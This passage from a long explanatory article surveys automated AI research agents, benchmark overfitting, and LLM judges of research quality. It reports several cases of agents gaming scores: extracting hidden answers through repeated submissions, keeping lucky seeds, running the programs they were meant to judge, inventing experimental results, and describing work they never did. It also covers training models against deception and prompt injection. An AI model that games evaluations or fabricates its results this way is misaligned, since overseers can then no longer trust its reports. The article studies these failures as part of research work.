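The ordinary loop, in which the agent learns from its own results, gained roughly twice as much as random edits on the benchmark score available to the agent. On the separate tests, it beat random edits by less than one percentage point on three tasks and by almost nothing on the fourth. Most of what the agent gained by learning from its own results applied only to the benchmark.

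DAPS changes the loop in three ways. It favours kinds of edit that the agent has rarely made, and it rejects proposals whose descriptions closely resemble any of the last 200 accepted ones. Every ten rounds, it checks the program's score on a separate test and returns to an earlier version if the visible score has risen too far above it. With all three changes, the loop kept 98% of its visible gain, and the share of the gain that carried over rose from 44% to 79%. On another set of tests that no part of the loop used, the share rose from 41% to 74%.

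The two changes that only encourage variety raised the share from 44% to 71% without using any separate test, which is good evidence that the narrowing itself caused much of the problem. Making the model's choices more random, a common suggestion, barely helped.

Some of the gap between the scores is probably harmless. A program that gets better at word problems may not improve as much on science questions, and a one-point gain means different things on different tests. But these differences don't explain why DAPS, with nearly the same gain on the visible score, did so much better on the same separate tests.

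### Stepping stones

A loss of variety is most harmful if important results depend on work that looked unpromising at first. The computer scientists Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley made the best-known case that they do. In *Abandoning Objectives* (2011), they evolved controllers for simulated robots that had to find their way through a maze. When they selected the robots that ended closest to the exit, the robots tended to get stuck in dead ends near it, because the real route first led away. On the harder of two mazes, this method succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, while selecting robots that ended up somewhere new, regardless of their distance from the exit, succeeded in 39 of 40.

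Stanley also helped to create Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked. He once bred a picture of a car from another user's picture of an alien face, whose eyes became the wheels. Someone trying to breed a car from the start would have had no reason to choose the face. In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), Stanley and Lehman argue that the steps towards an ambitious goal seldom resemble the goal, so selecting by a score that measures closeness to it discards them. Copernicus's system was one such step towards Kepler's.

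The maze makes novelty look more useful than it usually is. A robot's final position has only two coordinates and the walls limit where it can go, so a search for new positions will eventually reach the exit. When Lehman and Stanley removed the outer wall, novelty search usually failed too, because the robots could keep finding new places outside. Research has no such limit, so an agent could keep proposing new but useless experiments forever.

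Picbreeder's visitors chose pictures that interested them, not just ones that were new, so a developer who wanted to automate that choice would need a score for interest. The story of the car is also easier to tell in hindsight, because nobody retells the history of the faces that led nowhere. Many benchmarks also reward useful intermediate steps, such as a slightly faster program, which is often a good starting point for a much faster one.

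A developer can therefore keep the benchmark and add a reward for exploration, as *CURIO* (Feng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) does. It starts from Yuksekgonul and colleagues' objective, under which the model can drop a low-scoring direction before it has had time to develop it. A second network learns to predict how the model's internal state will change with each token the model writes. When the model picks a token other than its most likely one, it earns a bonus if the change was hard to predict and a penalty if it was easy.

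The bonus improved the average result over three runs on five of six mathematical problems, by up to 18.3%, and the model wrote more varied programs. Feng and colleagues caution that a surprising internal state is not necessarily a new or useful idea. Their results support rewarding exploration, but they do not show that the model kept any stepping stone it would otherwise have lost.

### A near-perfect score that carried over in part

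Even if an agent avoids these problems and reaches a very high score, its developer still has to find out whether the method works anywhere else. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reported on agents that worked on an AI safety problem: how to train a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This stands in for the problem people will face when they have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

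The score was the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student's result − teacher's result) / (result with correct answers − teacher's result)

Suppose the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the strong student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct answers. If the student reaches 75% after training on the teacher's answers alone, it has recovered 15 of the 20 points between 60% and 80%, so the PGR is 0.75.

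Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods to predict which of two chat replies people prefer. Their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel, sharing their findings and code, and reached 0.97 within five days. This took 800 agent-hours and cost about $18,000.

The agents also found ways to cheat that none of the researchers had predicted. An agent could discover a hidden answer by changing one prediction, submitting the whole set again and checking whether the score went up. Others tried many random seeds and kept the one that happened to score best. On a mathematics dataset, an agent noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct, so it could ignore the teacher. On a coding dataset, agents ran the programs they were supposed to judge. Anthropic, where much of the team works, detected and disqualified these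 entries.

Even the honest agents could submit as often as they liked, so by the end they had in effect tuned their methods to the test data. Results on new datasets are a better check, and Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports them for the two best methods. The method that had reached 0.97 on chat scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still twice the human result on coding. The runner-up scored 0.75 on mathematics but made performance on coding worse. Wen and colleagues attribute that failure to the method's heavy use of the strong model's untrained guesses, which were much less accurate for code.

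The team also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. It improved the score by half a point, which was within the noise. In the full report, Wen and colleagues say this method had scored 0.78 on chat, although Anthropic describes it as the agents' most effective. The trial shows that a method that scores well on small models can fail on a large one, but it doesn't show whether the 0.97 method would have failed too. Wen and colleagues suspect that asking the large model for a single-letter choice was too crude a way to draw on its knowledge.

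Variety also mattered here. Each agent had started with a different vague suggestion, such as reweighting the data. Agents without these suggestions soon converged on a few approaches, mainly having the student learn from its own answers. They made much less progress but still reached almost three times the human score.

### Several benchmarks at once

A follow-up in August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, had more success with transfer. Claude Opus 4.8 agents tried to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception and flattery. For each behaviour, five agents proposed and tested training methods, usually more than 150 in total. Each method had about half an hour on one graphics processor.

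The score combined three to five benchmarks. For each one, Chen and colleagues measured what fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect result the method had closed, then took the geometric mean of these fractions. A method scored zero overall if it brought no improvement on even a single benchmark. They also rejected methods that made the model noticeably worse at general knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

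The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the distance. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. Chen and colleagues then picked a method for each behaviour and applied it to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and the gains persisted. They also audited models with Petri, a tool that holds simulated conversations with a model to provoke bad behaviour. The trained models did better in almost every comparison.

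Using several benchmarks seems to have been important. One team of agents worked on a single benchmark for prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the distance on that benchmark and 69.4% on a second, but it closed only 2.0% on a third and did worse than no training on a fourth. Three other teams each worked on a single benchmark for jailbreaks, which are disguised requests for harmful help. All three improved on their own benchmark, but the average change on benchmarks they had not seen was close to zero.

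Higher scores also stopped predicting better behaviour at some point. For two of the behaviours, Chen and colleagues audited methods from different places on the leaderboard. Lower audit scores are safer:

| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Bottom of the leaderboard | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

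Nearly all the benefit came from getting as far as the middling method. For deception, the winning method did no better in the audit than the middling one, even though the agents made many more attempts to find it. This could be the start of over-optimisation, but small models may also have little room left to improve, and four methods for each behaviour are too few to tell.

These agents converged at least as strongly as the ones in the April study. For flattery, 98% of their methods used the same published technique. Yet the range of ideas had no clear relation to progress. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help, and the extra variety disappeared within about 20 methods. One likely reason variety didn't clearly help is that these agents began by reviewing the research literature, which already contained techniques that work, and converging early does little harm if the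 agents converge on a good method.

Forcing the agents to be original had mixed effects. In two extra runs, they could test only ideas that an LLM judge rated surprising enough. The benchmark scores were at least as good as before. In the audit, the resulting method was much safer on power-seeking but worse on flattery.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The trained model closed 65% of the gap to a perfect Petri score, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is more encouraging for large models than the failed trial in April. However, the agents were trying to improve the Petri score, so it could no longer serve as an independent check.

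### Practising on many tasks

An agent that practises on several benchmarks for one problem may still learn habits that suit only that problem. *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning* (Goldie, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces DiscoGen, a program that creates new research tasks. In each task, the agent writes part of a machine-learning algorithm and tests it on some datasets. DiscoGen then scores the algorithm on other datasets, which it adds only after the agent has finished. In one task, the agent designs a loss function and a network using two simulated environments, and DiscoGen scores the result on two others.

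DiscoGen makes so many tasks by combining a limited stock of parts. For most fields, the number of possible tasks is

6 × b × (2^m − 1) × (3^d − 2^(d+1) + 1)

Here m is the number of components the agent might have to write, d is the number of datasets and b is the number of versions of the surrounding code. Each dataset can be visible, hidden or unused, and the 6 comes from multiplying three goals by two starting points. Greenhouse gas prediction has two components, four datasets and one version, so it has 6 × 1 × 3 × 50 = 900 tasks. The total over 14 fields is about 99 billion, but 98% of these are in one field, reinforcement learning with several agents. Goldie and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the field first and then a task within it.

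To test whether practice on more tasks helps, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrite the instructions for a DeepSeek agent 30 times, using the agent's results on 1, 5, 10 or 30 different tasks. They then rated the agent on new tasks with Elo scores, which chess players also use. Higher is better:

| Practice tasks | Familiar fields, visible datasets | Familiar fields, hidden datasets | New fields, hidden datasets |
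|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 955 | 965 | 983 |
| 5 | 1,063 | 978 | 994 |
| 10 | 935 | 991 | 1,000 |
| 30 | 1,047 | 1,067 | 1,024 |

More practice tasks led to better results on hidden datasets. In familiar fields, instructions from 30 tasks scored 102 points higher than instructions from one task, which would correspond to winning about 64% of comparisons. In new fields the lead was 41 points, or about 56%, and the margins of error overlap. Instructions from five tasks ranked first on the visible datasets but third on the hidden ones, so judging by the visible datasets would have led to the wrong choice.

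The experiment changed only the agent's instructions, so it doesn't show whether training a model's weights on such tasks would help more. A model could learn far more from thousands of tasks than a page of instructions can hold, but it could also learn the quirks that all of DiscoGen's tasks share. Every task comes with a fixed measure of success, and the agent never has to decide which question is worth studying.

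Goldie and colleagues tested three open models on a fixed set of DiscoGen tasks, and the models produced working code in only 52% to 66% of attempts. Many attempts failed because of simple programming errors, or because the code worked only with the exact dimensions of the datasets the agent had practised on. On the hidden datasets, the best model had an Elo score of 998, compared with 1,144 for the standard human-designed algorithms.

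## Building an LLM judge of research and testing it against experts

Many research questions have no measure of success that a program could compute. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) collects 15 unpublished research directions from scientists, mostly at US national laboratories. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output fails. An agent given this question must first decide which experiment would answer it, and two good answers may have no measurement in common. To score such work automatically, a developer needs an LLM judge.

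The developer has to decide what the judge will look at and where its standard of quality will come from. Most judges of research follow one of three designs:

| Design | What the judge looks at | Source of its standard |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating peer review | The finished paper | Reviewing guidelines or past reviews |
| Learning from citations | A title and abstract | Which papers other researchers went on to cite |
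| A rubric for each task | The code, results and history of an attempt | Criteria specific to that task |

### Imitating peer reviewers

The AI Scientist project has used a simulated reviewer from the start. In *The AI Scientist* (2024), GPT-4o reviewed 500 papers from ICLR 2022. It was given one sample review, checked its work five times and combined five reviews of each paper. Its verdicts matched the conference's decisions 70% of the time, compared with 73% for the two committees at NeurIPS 2021.

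Accuracy is a poor measure here because conferences reject most papers, so a judge can do well by rejecting everything. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of accepted papers that the judge accepts and the share of rejected papers that it rejects. Yamada and colleagues report it for their 2026 version, which runs on the newer o4-mini model. The model writes five reviews, scoring soundness, presentation and contribution in each, and then merges them.

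| Judge | Rejected papers it accepted | Accepted papers it rejected | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second committee, NeurIPS 2021 | 17% | 52% | 66% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2017–2024 | 45% | 17% | 69% |
| Automated Reviewer, ICLR 2025 | 52% | 17% | 66% |

The row for ICLR 2025 is the fairest test, because o4-mini could not have seen those decisions during its training. The Automated Reviewer has the same balanced accuracy as the human committee but tends to make the opposite error. It accepted half of the papers that ICLR had rejected, while the committee rejected half of the papers that the other committee had accepted. ICLR accepted 32% of papers in 2025, so out of every 100 submissions the Automated Reviewer would accept about 62, including 35 that the conference rejected. A developer could raise the acceptance threshold, but the judge would then reject more good papers.

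Yamada and colleagues add that the comparison is inexact because the humans and the model judged different papers at different conferences. On the papers up to 2024, the model's plain accuracy was 65%, the same as a program that always rejects would get.

*CycleResearcher* (Weng, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) fine-tuned a language model to review papers, rather than just prompting one, using the reviews of 4,189 papers from ICLR 2024. For each new paper, the model writes several reviews, from the harshest to the most generous, and averages their scores. Its average error in predicting papers' scores was 26.89% lower than that of individual human reviewers.

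It is possible to beat a human reviewer on this measure without reading the papers. If the intraclass correlation is 0.25, with a variance of 1 between papers and 3 between reviewers of the same paper, a single human reviewer typically misses a paper's average score by about 1.7 points. Someone who gave every paper the overall average score would miss by about 1 point, which is 42% less. A low average error therefore does not prove that the trained reviewer is better than this constant score, though it may be far better.

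Both of these judges read only the paper, so they can't check whether the experiments it reports were run. Weng and colleagues used their reviewer to train an agent that writes papers, and to save time they had the agent invent its experimental results. The trained agent's papers still averaged 5.36 in simulated review, between human preprints (5.24) and accepted papers (5.69). Access to the code would have shown that no experiments had been run.

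Past reviews are also awkward training data. Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, point out that conference records usually pair a reviewer's first criticisms with a score from after the discussion, when the reviewer may have changed their mind. The team therefore left the scores out. They also avoided using an LLM judge as the reward, because its scores often vary with the model and instructions. Instead, they reward their reviewing agent for writing reviews close in meaning to real ones and for citing papers it found in its searches. This makes false citations easy to catch, but the agent produces a written review, and a developer who trains a research agent with GRPO still needs a numerical score.

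### Learning from citations

A judge can learn which papers other researchers found useful instead of imitating reviewers. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) started with 2.1 million papers published up to 2024, paired papers from the same field and a similar date, and kept the 720,341 pairs in which one paper had significantly more citations. The judge reads both titles and abstracts, reasons about them and picks one paper. It is trained with GRPO, with a reward of 1 for picking the more cited paper and 0 otherwise.

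The matching is necessary because citation counts depend heavily on a paper's age and field. Without it, the judge could learn to favor older papers and papers in larger fields.

Language models often favour whichever option comes first, so the team tested every pair in both orders and counted an answer as correct only if the judge picked the right paper both times. Under this rule, a judge that always picks the first paper scores 0% and one that guesses at random scores 25%. These are the results for their 30-billion-parameter judge:

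| Test | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Citations, papers up to 2024 | 69.7 | 82.7 |
| Citations, papers from 2025 | 71.7 | 83.1 |
| Review scores at ICLR | 76.8 | 88.5 |
| Attention online | 78.1 | 86.3 |

GPT-5.4, a much stronger model without this training, scored 81.6% on the first test, which is within the margin of error of the trained judge's score. Training on citations also improved the judge's predictions of review scores and online attention, so it learned something more general than citation habits. The improvement remained when both papers in a pair came from the same researcher, which makes it unlikely that the judge was just recognising the work of famous authors.

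Citations are still an incomplete signal of a paper's impact. Tong and colleagues define impact as the total citations a paper can expect over all future years, but they can count only those it has received so far. They acknowledge that some important papers get few citations at first. For example, a judge trained this way in 1550 would have learned little about the value of Copernicus's system.

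Citations also measure how much other researchers use a paper more than whether it is sound. In one of the team's examples, the judge correctly ranks a paper on an optimisation algorithm above one on generating training data, on the grounds that optimisation methods will stay useful for longer. That forecast would be just as sensible if the algorithm's experiments contained a serious error. Judging an agent's proposal adds a further problem, because the abstract of a published paper at least reports results that someone obtained, while the judge cannot tell whether a proposal would produce the results it promises.

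Tong and colleagues defend their approach by appealing to Hume's standard of taste, but Hume relied on qualified critics. A citation count gives the same weight to a specialist who rebuilt the experiment as to an author who needed a reference for an introduction.

To turn the judge's verdicts into a reward, the team has it compare each idea in a group with every other idea, two at a time. An idea's reward is the share of its comparisons that it wins. In a group of three where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each idea gets 0.5, so the group provides no training signal for GRPO.

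An outside check of the judge in *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) gave a lower figure. In 46 of 60 cases (77%), the judge agreed with human annotators about which of two research proposals would have more impact. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 65% to 86%. The annotators were also predicting impact, so their agreement with the judge doesn't show that the predictions are right.

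### A rubric for each task

School examiners face a simpler version of the problem, and they solve it with a marking scheme. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) tested language models as examiners. With a rubric, small, cheap models gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without it, the models gave higher scores and disagreed more. But nearly all of the rubric's value came from the official answer, which doesn't exist for research on an open question.

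Falck and colleagues chose a task that comes close to having one. Their collection, Replica, contains 310 figures from 100 papers on machine learning and its use in science, published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, they remove one results figure from a paper and give the agent the rest of the paper, the figure's caption, 60 minutes and a seventh of a high-end graphics processor. The agent has to recreate the figure by running real experiments, then write up what it did. Many of the original experiments needed far more computing power, so the agent may run a smaller version that stays faithful to the original.

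Claude Opus 4.7 writes a rubric for each task from a short set of general instructions. One task comes from a paper of 2000 on boosting, a method that adds up many very simple decision rules. The missing figure should have ten panels, one for each input variable, with a similar U-shaped curve in each. For the scientific claim, the rubric sets these marks:

- 0 if the curves are flat or wildly different and the agent does not admit that this contradicts the theory
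- 0.5 if only some of the panels have roughly the right shape
- 1 if all ten clearly do, or if the agent honestly points out a small remaining asymmetry

Another part of the rubric gives 0.5 to an agent that uses more complicated decision rules than the paper did, because the result no longer splits neatly into ten curves. If the rubric gave only a general instruction to reward faithful work, each judge would have to work that out itself.

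Claude does not see the original figure when it writes the rubric. This stops it from basing marks on axis ranges, formatting and exact values instead of the paper's claims, but also means it has to guess what the figure shows. In the rubric for a 2002 paper on recurrent neural networks, Claude inferred from the rest of the paper that the missing figure would compare two types of network, and it gave a plot with only one type a mark of 0.5 for appearance. If the original figure has only one curve, a faithful copy would lose marks unless the judge overrules the rubric.

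The judge, a coding agent (GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex), does see the original. It has ten minutes to examine the research agent's files, code, saved versions and full transcript, and it can rerun the code. This guards against a convincing figure with no proper experiment behind it. In another task from the 2002 paper, a network was supposed to learn to produce a regular signal but didn't. One agent chose starting values that steered the network towards the expected behaviour, then picked a moment in training that showed the desired result. A judge that saw only the figure would probably have given this attempt a high mark, but the Replica judge scored it well below an attempt that had trained the network properly.

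The agent being trained never sees the rubric, so it cannot work towards particular items. Lee and colleagues, by contrast, told their agents every condition in advance, because they wanted the difficulty to come from doing the research rather than from guessing what the scientists wanted. Telling agents the criteria is fairer in a test but riskier in training, where an agent has thousands of attempts to learn how to satisfy each item with little effort.

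The two teams also get their standards from different places. Lee and colleagues asked the scientists who proposed each direction what a successful paper would have to establish. An AI agent drafted the rubrics from their answers, and the scientists made 112 edits. Falck and colleagues rely on Claude alone, which makes it easy to add tasks but ties the standard to one model. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites evidence that a model's rubrics are consistent with one another but differ considerably from other models' rubrics. It also warns that a bad enough rubric is worse than no rubric.

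### What an equal average assumes

The Replica judge gives a mark from 0 to 1 for each of five criteria: how closely the figure resembles the original, whether it supports the paper's claim, whether the experiment implements what the paper describes, how well the agent used its computing budget, and whether it acted with integrity. The reward is the average. This assumes that a gain of 0.1 is worth the same on every criterion and that a high mark on one can make up for a low mark on another. Here are two invented attempts:

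| Attempt | Resemblance | Claim | Implementation | Use of budget | Integrity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, partly failed | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Hand-picked result | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 0.68 |

The judge detected the dishonesty and gave that attempt no marks for integrity, but the attempt still has the higher average score. Under Faraday's instructions, fabricated work is supposed to score 0, but averaging alone does not enforce this rule. Applying it to the whole attempt would reverse the ranking.

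Lee and colleagues do not allow such trade-offs. A submission must satisfy every item on integrity, completeness and the scientist's own conditions. None of the 135 submissions from nine agents did, and 114 failed on integrity, most often because the paper described work the agent had not done or gave numbers that contradicted its records. This pass-or-fail rule is informative as a test but would be useless as a reward for these agents, because every attempt would score 0 and there would be no differences in score for GRPO to learn from. A developer could compromise by multiplying the average of the other four marks by the mark for integrity. The honest attempt would then score 0.5 and the hand-picked one 0.

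Criteria with equal weights can also have unequal influence. If all eight attempts at a task get full marks for integrity, that criterion doesn't affect which of them GRPO reinforces. Scores for resemblance and for support of the claim will often rise and fall together, because both depend on how the figure turned out, so they can act like one criterion with double weight.

### Comparing the judge with experts

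To test whether the judge's scores matched expert opinion, Falck and colleagues collected 117 rankings from 20 people who had a doctorate or were working towards one. The experts received the same kinds of material as the judge and did not know which agent had produced which attempt. The team paid them £150 per task, which helps explain why such studies stay small.

The 117 rankings come from two separate studies. In the larger one, 19 experts produced 76 rankings of six attempts each, spread over ten tasks. The team compared these rankings with those of the rubric judge and of a plain judge, which used the same model but had one fixed set of instructions, similar to what the experts received. Kendall's tau converts directly into the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order:

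| Rankings compared | Kendall's tau | Pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Rubric judge with itself, run again | 0.66 | 83% |
| Plain judge with itself, run again | 0.46 | 73% |
| One expert with another | 0.30 | 65% |
| Rubric judge with experts | 0.19 | 60% |
| Plain judge with experts | 0.15 | 58% |

Two random rankings would agree on 50% of pairs, so the rubric judge agreed with the experts only a little more often than chance. It agreed with itself much more often than experts agreed with one another.

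The figures are low partly because the team looked for tasks on which the two judges disagreed most, since tasks on which they agree cannot show which judge is better. When the judges rank two attempts in opposite orders, an expert has to agree with exactly one of them, so on such pairs the two judges' agreement with experts always averages 50%, however good the judges are. Both would probably do better on a random sample of tasks, so 0.19 is not an estimate of how well the rubric judge usually matches experts.

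Using disputed pairs is an efficient way to compare the judges, but the result was inconclusive. Experts agreed with the rubric judge on 63% of these pairs. If they were equally likely to agree with either judge, a split at least this lopsided would still occur about 11% of the time.

Disagreement between experts also limits how well any judge can do. If two experts agree with each other at a tau of 0.30, a judge that perfectly captured their shared view would, in a simple model, reach about 0.47 with either of them. The rubric judge reached 0.19, which is well below that and also below what a second expert achieved on the same tasks.

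The smaller study used 41 expert rankings, each comparing one attempt by Faraday, one by Claude and one by Codex. The team picked cases in which the judge had scored Faraday at least 0.2 higher than both others. Experts ranked Faraday first in 29 of the 41, or 71%, compared with the third expected by chance. This is the best evidence that large differences in the judge's scores match expert preferences. But the study has no comparison group of cases in which the judge saw no advantage for Faraday. If experts preferred Faraday's work just as often in those cases, the result would be evidence of Faraday's quality but not of the judge's accuracy.

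Experts tend to agree with the judge when it gives Faraday a large advantage, and the rubric may bring the judge slightly closer to them on disputed cases. This supports a weaker claim than the one in the announcement by Falck and colleagues, who wrote that the study was meant to validate that the judge "captures the research taste of experts". The scores also have to distinguish between eight attempts by the same agent. A fair test of that would have experts rank random groups of attempts from the training run.

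LLM judges have done better in two more recent tests on research ideas. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 ideas, and the average correlation between their scores was 0.57. GPT-6 Astra's scores had a correlation of 0.59 with the experts' scores, compared with 0.43 for a much smaller model. Astra agreed with the experts as closely as they agreed with one another on every criterion except soundness, where the experts also agreed least.

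*IdeaScientist* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.56 between two experts' scores on 50 proposals, and correlations of 0.51 to 0.59 between its three best LLM judges' scores and the average of the two experts' scores. The judges did slightly worse than the experts despite the similar correlations, because an average is less noisy than one person's scores and so easier to match. A third expert whose scores had a correlation of 0.56 with those of each of the other two would have a correlation of about 0.63 with their average.

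These results are not directly comparable with those of the Replica study. A correlation of 0.57 corresponds to a tau of about 0.39 if the scores follow a bell curve, so the experts who scored ideas agreed somewhat more than those in the Replica study. The ideas also came from several systems, and the researchers did not select them for disagreement between judges. Nobody had carried out the ideas, so the judges did not have to work out whether an experiment had tested what it was supposed to test.

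### Measuring the judge's noise

The same judge can give the same attempt a different score each time, because language models choose their words partly at random. Under GRPO, an attempt that was merely lucky with its judge gets reinforced. A developer can reduce the problem by having the judge score each attempt m times and using the average:

noise share = (judge variance / m) / (true variance + judge variance / m)

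Judge variance is how much the scores of one attempt vary when the judge scores it repeatedly. True variance is how much the attempts' average scores would differ if the judge could score each one infinitely many times. If both are 1, the judge's noise accounts for 1 / (1 + 1), or 50%, of the variance in scores based on a single judgement. Averaging three judgements lowers that share to 0.333 / 1.333, or 25%, and averaging eight lowers it to 0.125 / 1.125, or 11%. Going from one judgement to three removes more noise than going from three to eight, and it takes two extra judgements instead of five.

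Falck and colleagues measured this on 16 groups of eight attempts from Faraday's training, scoring every attempt eight times with each judge. The plain judge needed eight judgements per attempt to match the noise share the rubric judge reached with three. According to the formula, the plain judge's variance, relative to the true variance, must have been about 2.7 times the rubric judge's. Each training step involved 80 attempts and each judgement could take ten minutes, so three judgements per attempt take up to 40 hours of judging per step, and eight would take up to 107.

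The noise share can change during training even if the judge stays the same. Suppose the agent's attempts become more alike, so the true variance falls from 1 to 0.25 while the judge variance stays at 1. With three judgements, the noise share rises from 25% to 57%. A developer who measured it only at the start would not notice that most of the differences in reward had become random.

"True variance" is a misleading name, because it includes anything the judge rewards consistently, whether or not experts would. For example, a judge's habit of always giving extra marks to long write-ups would count as true variance, not noise. Suppose a judge's scores vary for three reasons, each with a variance of 1: qualities that experts also value, consistent quirks of the judge, and noise. With one judgement, the qualities that experts value account for a third of the variation. Averaging eight judgements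 raises that share to 47%, but no number of judgements can raise it above 50%, because averaging reduces only the noise.

The Replica figures suggest that noise was not the main reason for the rubric judge's low agreement with experts. If its tau of 0.19 comes from single runs, the same simple model implies that removing all the noise would raise it only to about 0.21. The plain judge, which is noisier, would rise from 0.15 to about 0.19. Much of the rubric judge's small lead may therefore come from more consistent scores rather than a better measure of replication quality.

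## How LLM judges misjudge research

Averaging repeated scores reduces a judge's noise but not its consistent biases. A developer can find many of these biases before training starts by having the judge score work of known quality, or by changing something that should not affect the score and checking whether it does.

### Scores that barely separate good work from bad

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* reports a survey in which scientists rated hypotheses that language models had written about the scientists' own research. The researchers collected 121,640 preprints, mostly in biology and medicine, and used a model to extract the puzzle behind each one, leaving out the authors' answer. Twenty-six language models then proposed hypotheses. Each scientist rated five hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness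 to pursue them. Of 112,101 scientists invited, 5,259 supplied 25,139 usable sets of ratings.

Three LLM judges rated the same hypotheses on the same scales. The correlation between their ratings and the scientists' was at most 0.35 for any quality. The scientists often gave weak ideas very low marks, while the judges put almost everything in the upper middle of the scale. Encouraging the judges to use extreme scores raised the standard deviation of their ratings by only 0.33 points.

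The researchers also tested common automatic measures of novelty. Some count the word sequences in a hypothesis that do not appear in the background text, and others measure how far its meaning is from that text or how surprising a language model finds it. On 5,000 pairs in which a scientist had rated one hypothesis as more novel, these measures picked the right one about as often as a coin toss. The judges' results on the same pairs depended on how the researchers asked:

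| Judge | Right when it scored each hypothesis separately (%) | Right when it compared the two directly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 53 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 41 | 55 |
| o4-mini Deep Research | 43 | 61 |

The separate scores did worse than chance because the judges often gave both hypotheses the same score, which counted as wrong. If Gemini was right on 53% of the pairs where it gave the two hypotheses different scores, it must have tied on about 43% of all pairs. Direct comparison rules out ties, but the judges' answers changed when the researchers swapped the order of the two hypotheses or asked whether B was worse instead of whether A was better.

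A narrow range of scores is not always a problem for training, because GRPO uses only the relative differences between scores within a group. But those small differences have to reflect real differences in quality, and the agent learns nothing from ties.

LLM judges show the same pattern when they score whole papers. In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), Sharma, Joachims and Dean had GPT-4o review papers submitted to ICLR 2025, and nearly all its scores fell between 6 and 7, regardless of what human reviewers had thought. The survey *AI for Auto-Research* (2026) lists a study of 1,441 papers in which LLM reviewers classed 95.8% of the rejected ones as acceptable. Some models are more lenient than others. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), phrases such as "highly recommend" appeared in 47 of 50 reviews by a Llama model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by humans.

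A low average error can hide this fault. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes an automated system that rewrote a judge's instructions to bring its code quality scores closer to reference scores. One rewrite deleted the whole rubric. The judge then returned nothing usable, so the software recorded every score as 3 out of 5, and the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92.

### A small model trained on experts' preferences

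The researchers who ran the hypothesis survey used its ratings to train Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model, to predict which of two hypotheses a scientist would rate higher. A version trained only on biology was right on 69% of pairs for novelty, 62% for feasibility and 67% for probability. A general version was right on about 63% of pairs for novelty.

The general model's lead over the best judge in the table is therefore small when that judge compares hypotheses directly, though the trained model scores each hypothesis separately and avoids the problem with wording. The researchers also point out that their models beat the 61% agreement they measured between conference reviewers. But those reviewers compared whole papers, while the model predicted the choices of one scientist whose own ideas were in its prompt. Nobody measured how often a second scientist would have agreed with the first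 about the same hypotheses.

A model trained on experts' ratings can also learn their biases. The scientists rated hypotheses that resembled their own work as more feasible and more likely to be true, though less novel, and were more willing to pursue them. A one-point rise in the probability rating increased their willingness about two and a half times as much as a one-point rise in the novelty rating. Highly cited scientists were less willing to pursue the hypotheses, even though they rated them no lower than others did. All the scientists knew an AI had written the hypotheses, which may have affected their ratings. The researchers did not train the model on willingness, so it should not have learned the highly cited scientists' reluctance, but it probably did learn the preference for familiar ideas.

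### Do judges favour text written by language models?

In the hypothesis survey, two of the judges also rated the authors' own hypotheses. Both judges rated the LLM-written hypotheses as more novel on average. DeepSeek R1 gave them 7.30 and the authors' 6.20, while Gemini 2.5 Flash gave them 6.67 and the authors' 4.36. This does not prove that the judges were wrong, because no scientist rated both kinds.

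Leniency towards weak papers can also look like favouritism towards papers written with a language model's help. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews. At ICLR, reviewers who had used a language model scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. But LLM-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, and these reviewers were lenient towards weak papers of every kind. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the extra generosity towards LLM-assisted papers shrank from 0.38 points to 0.10, which could be chance.

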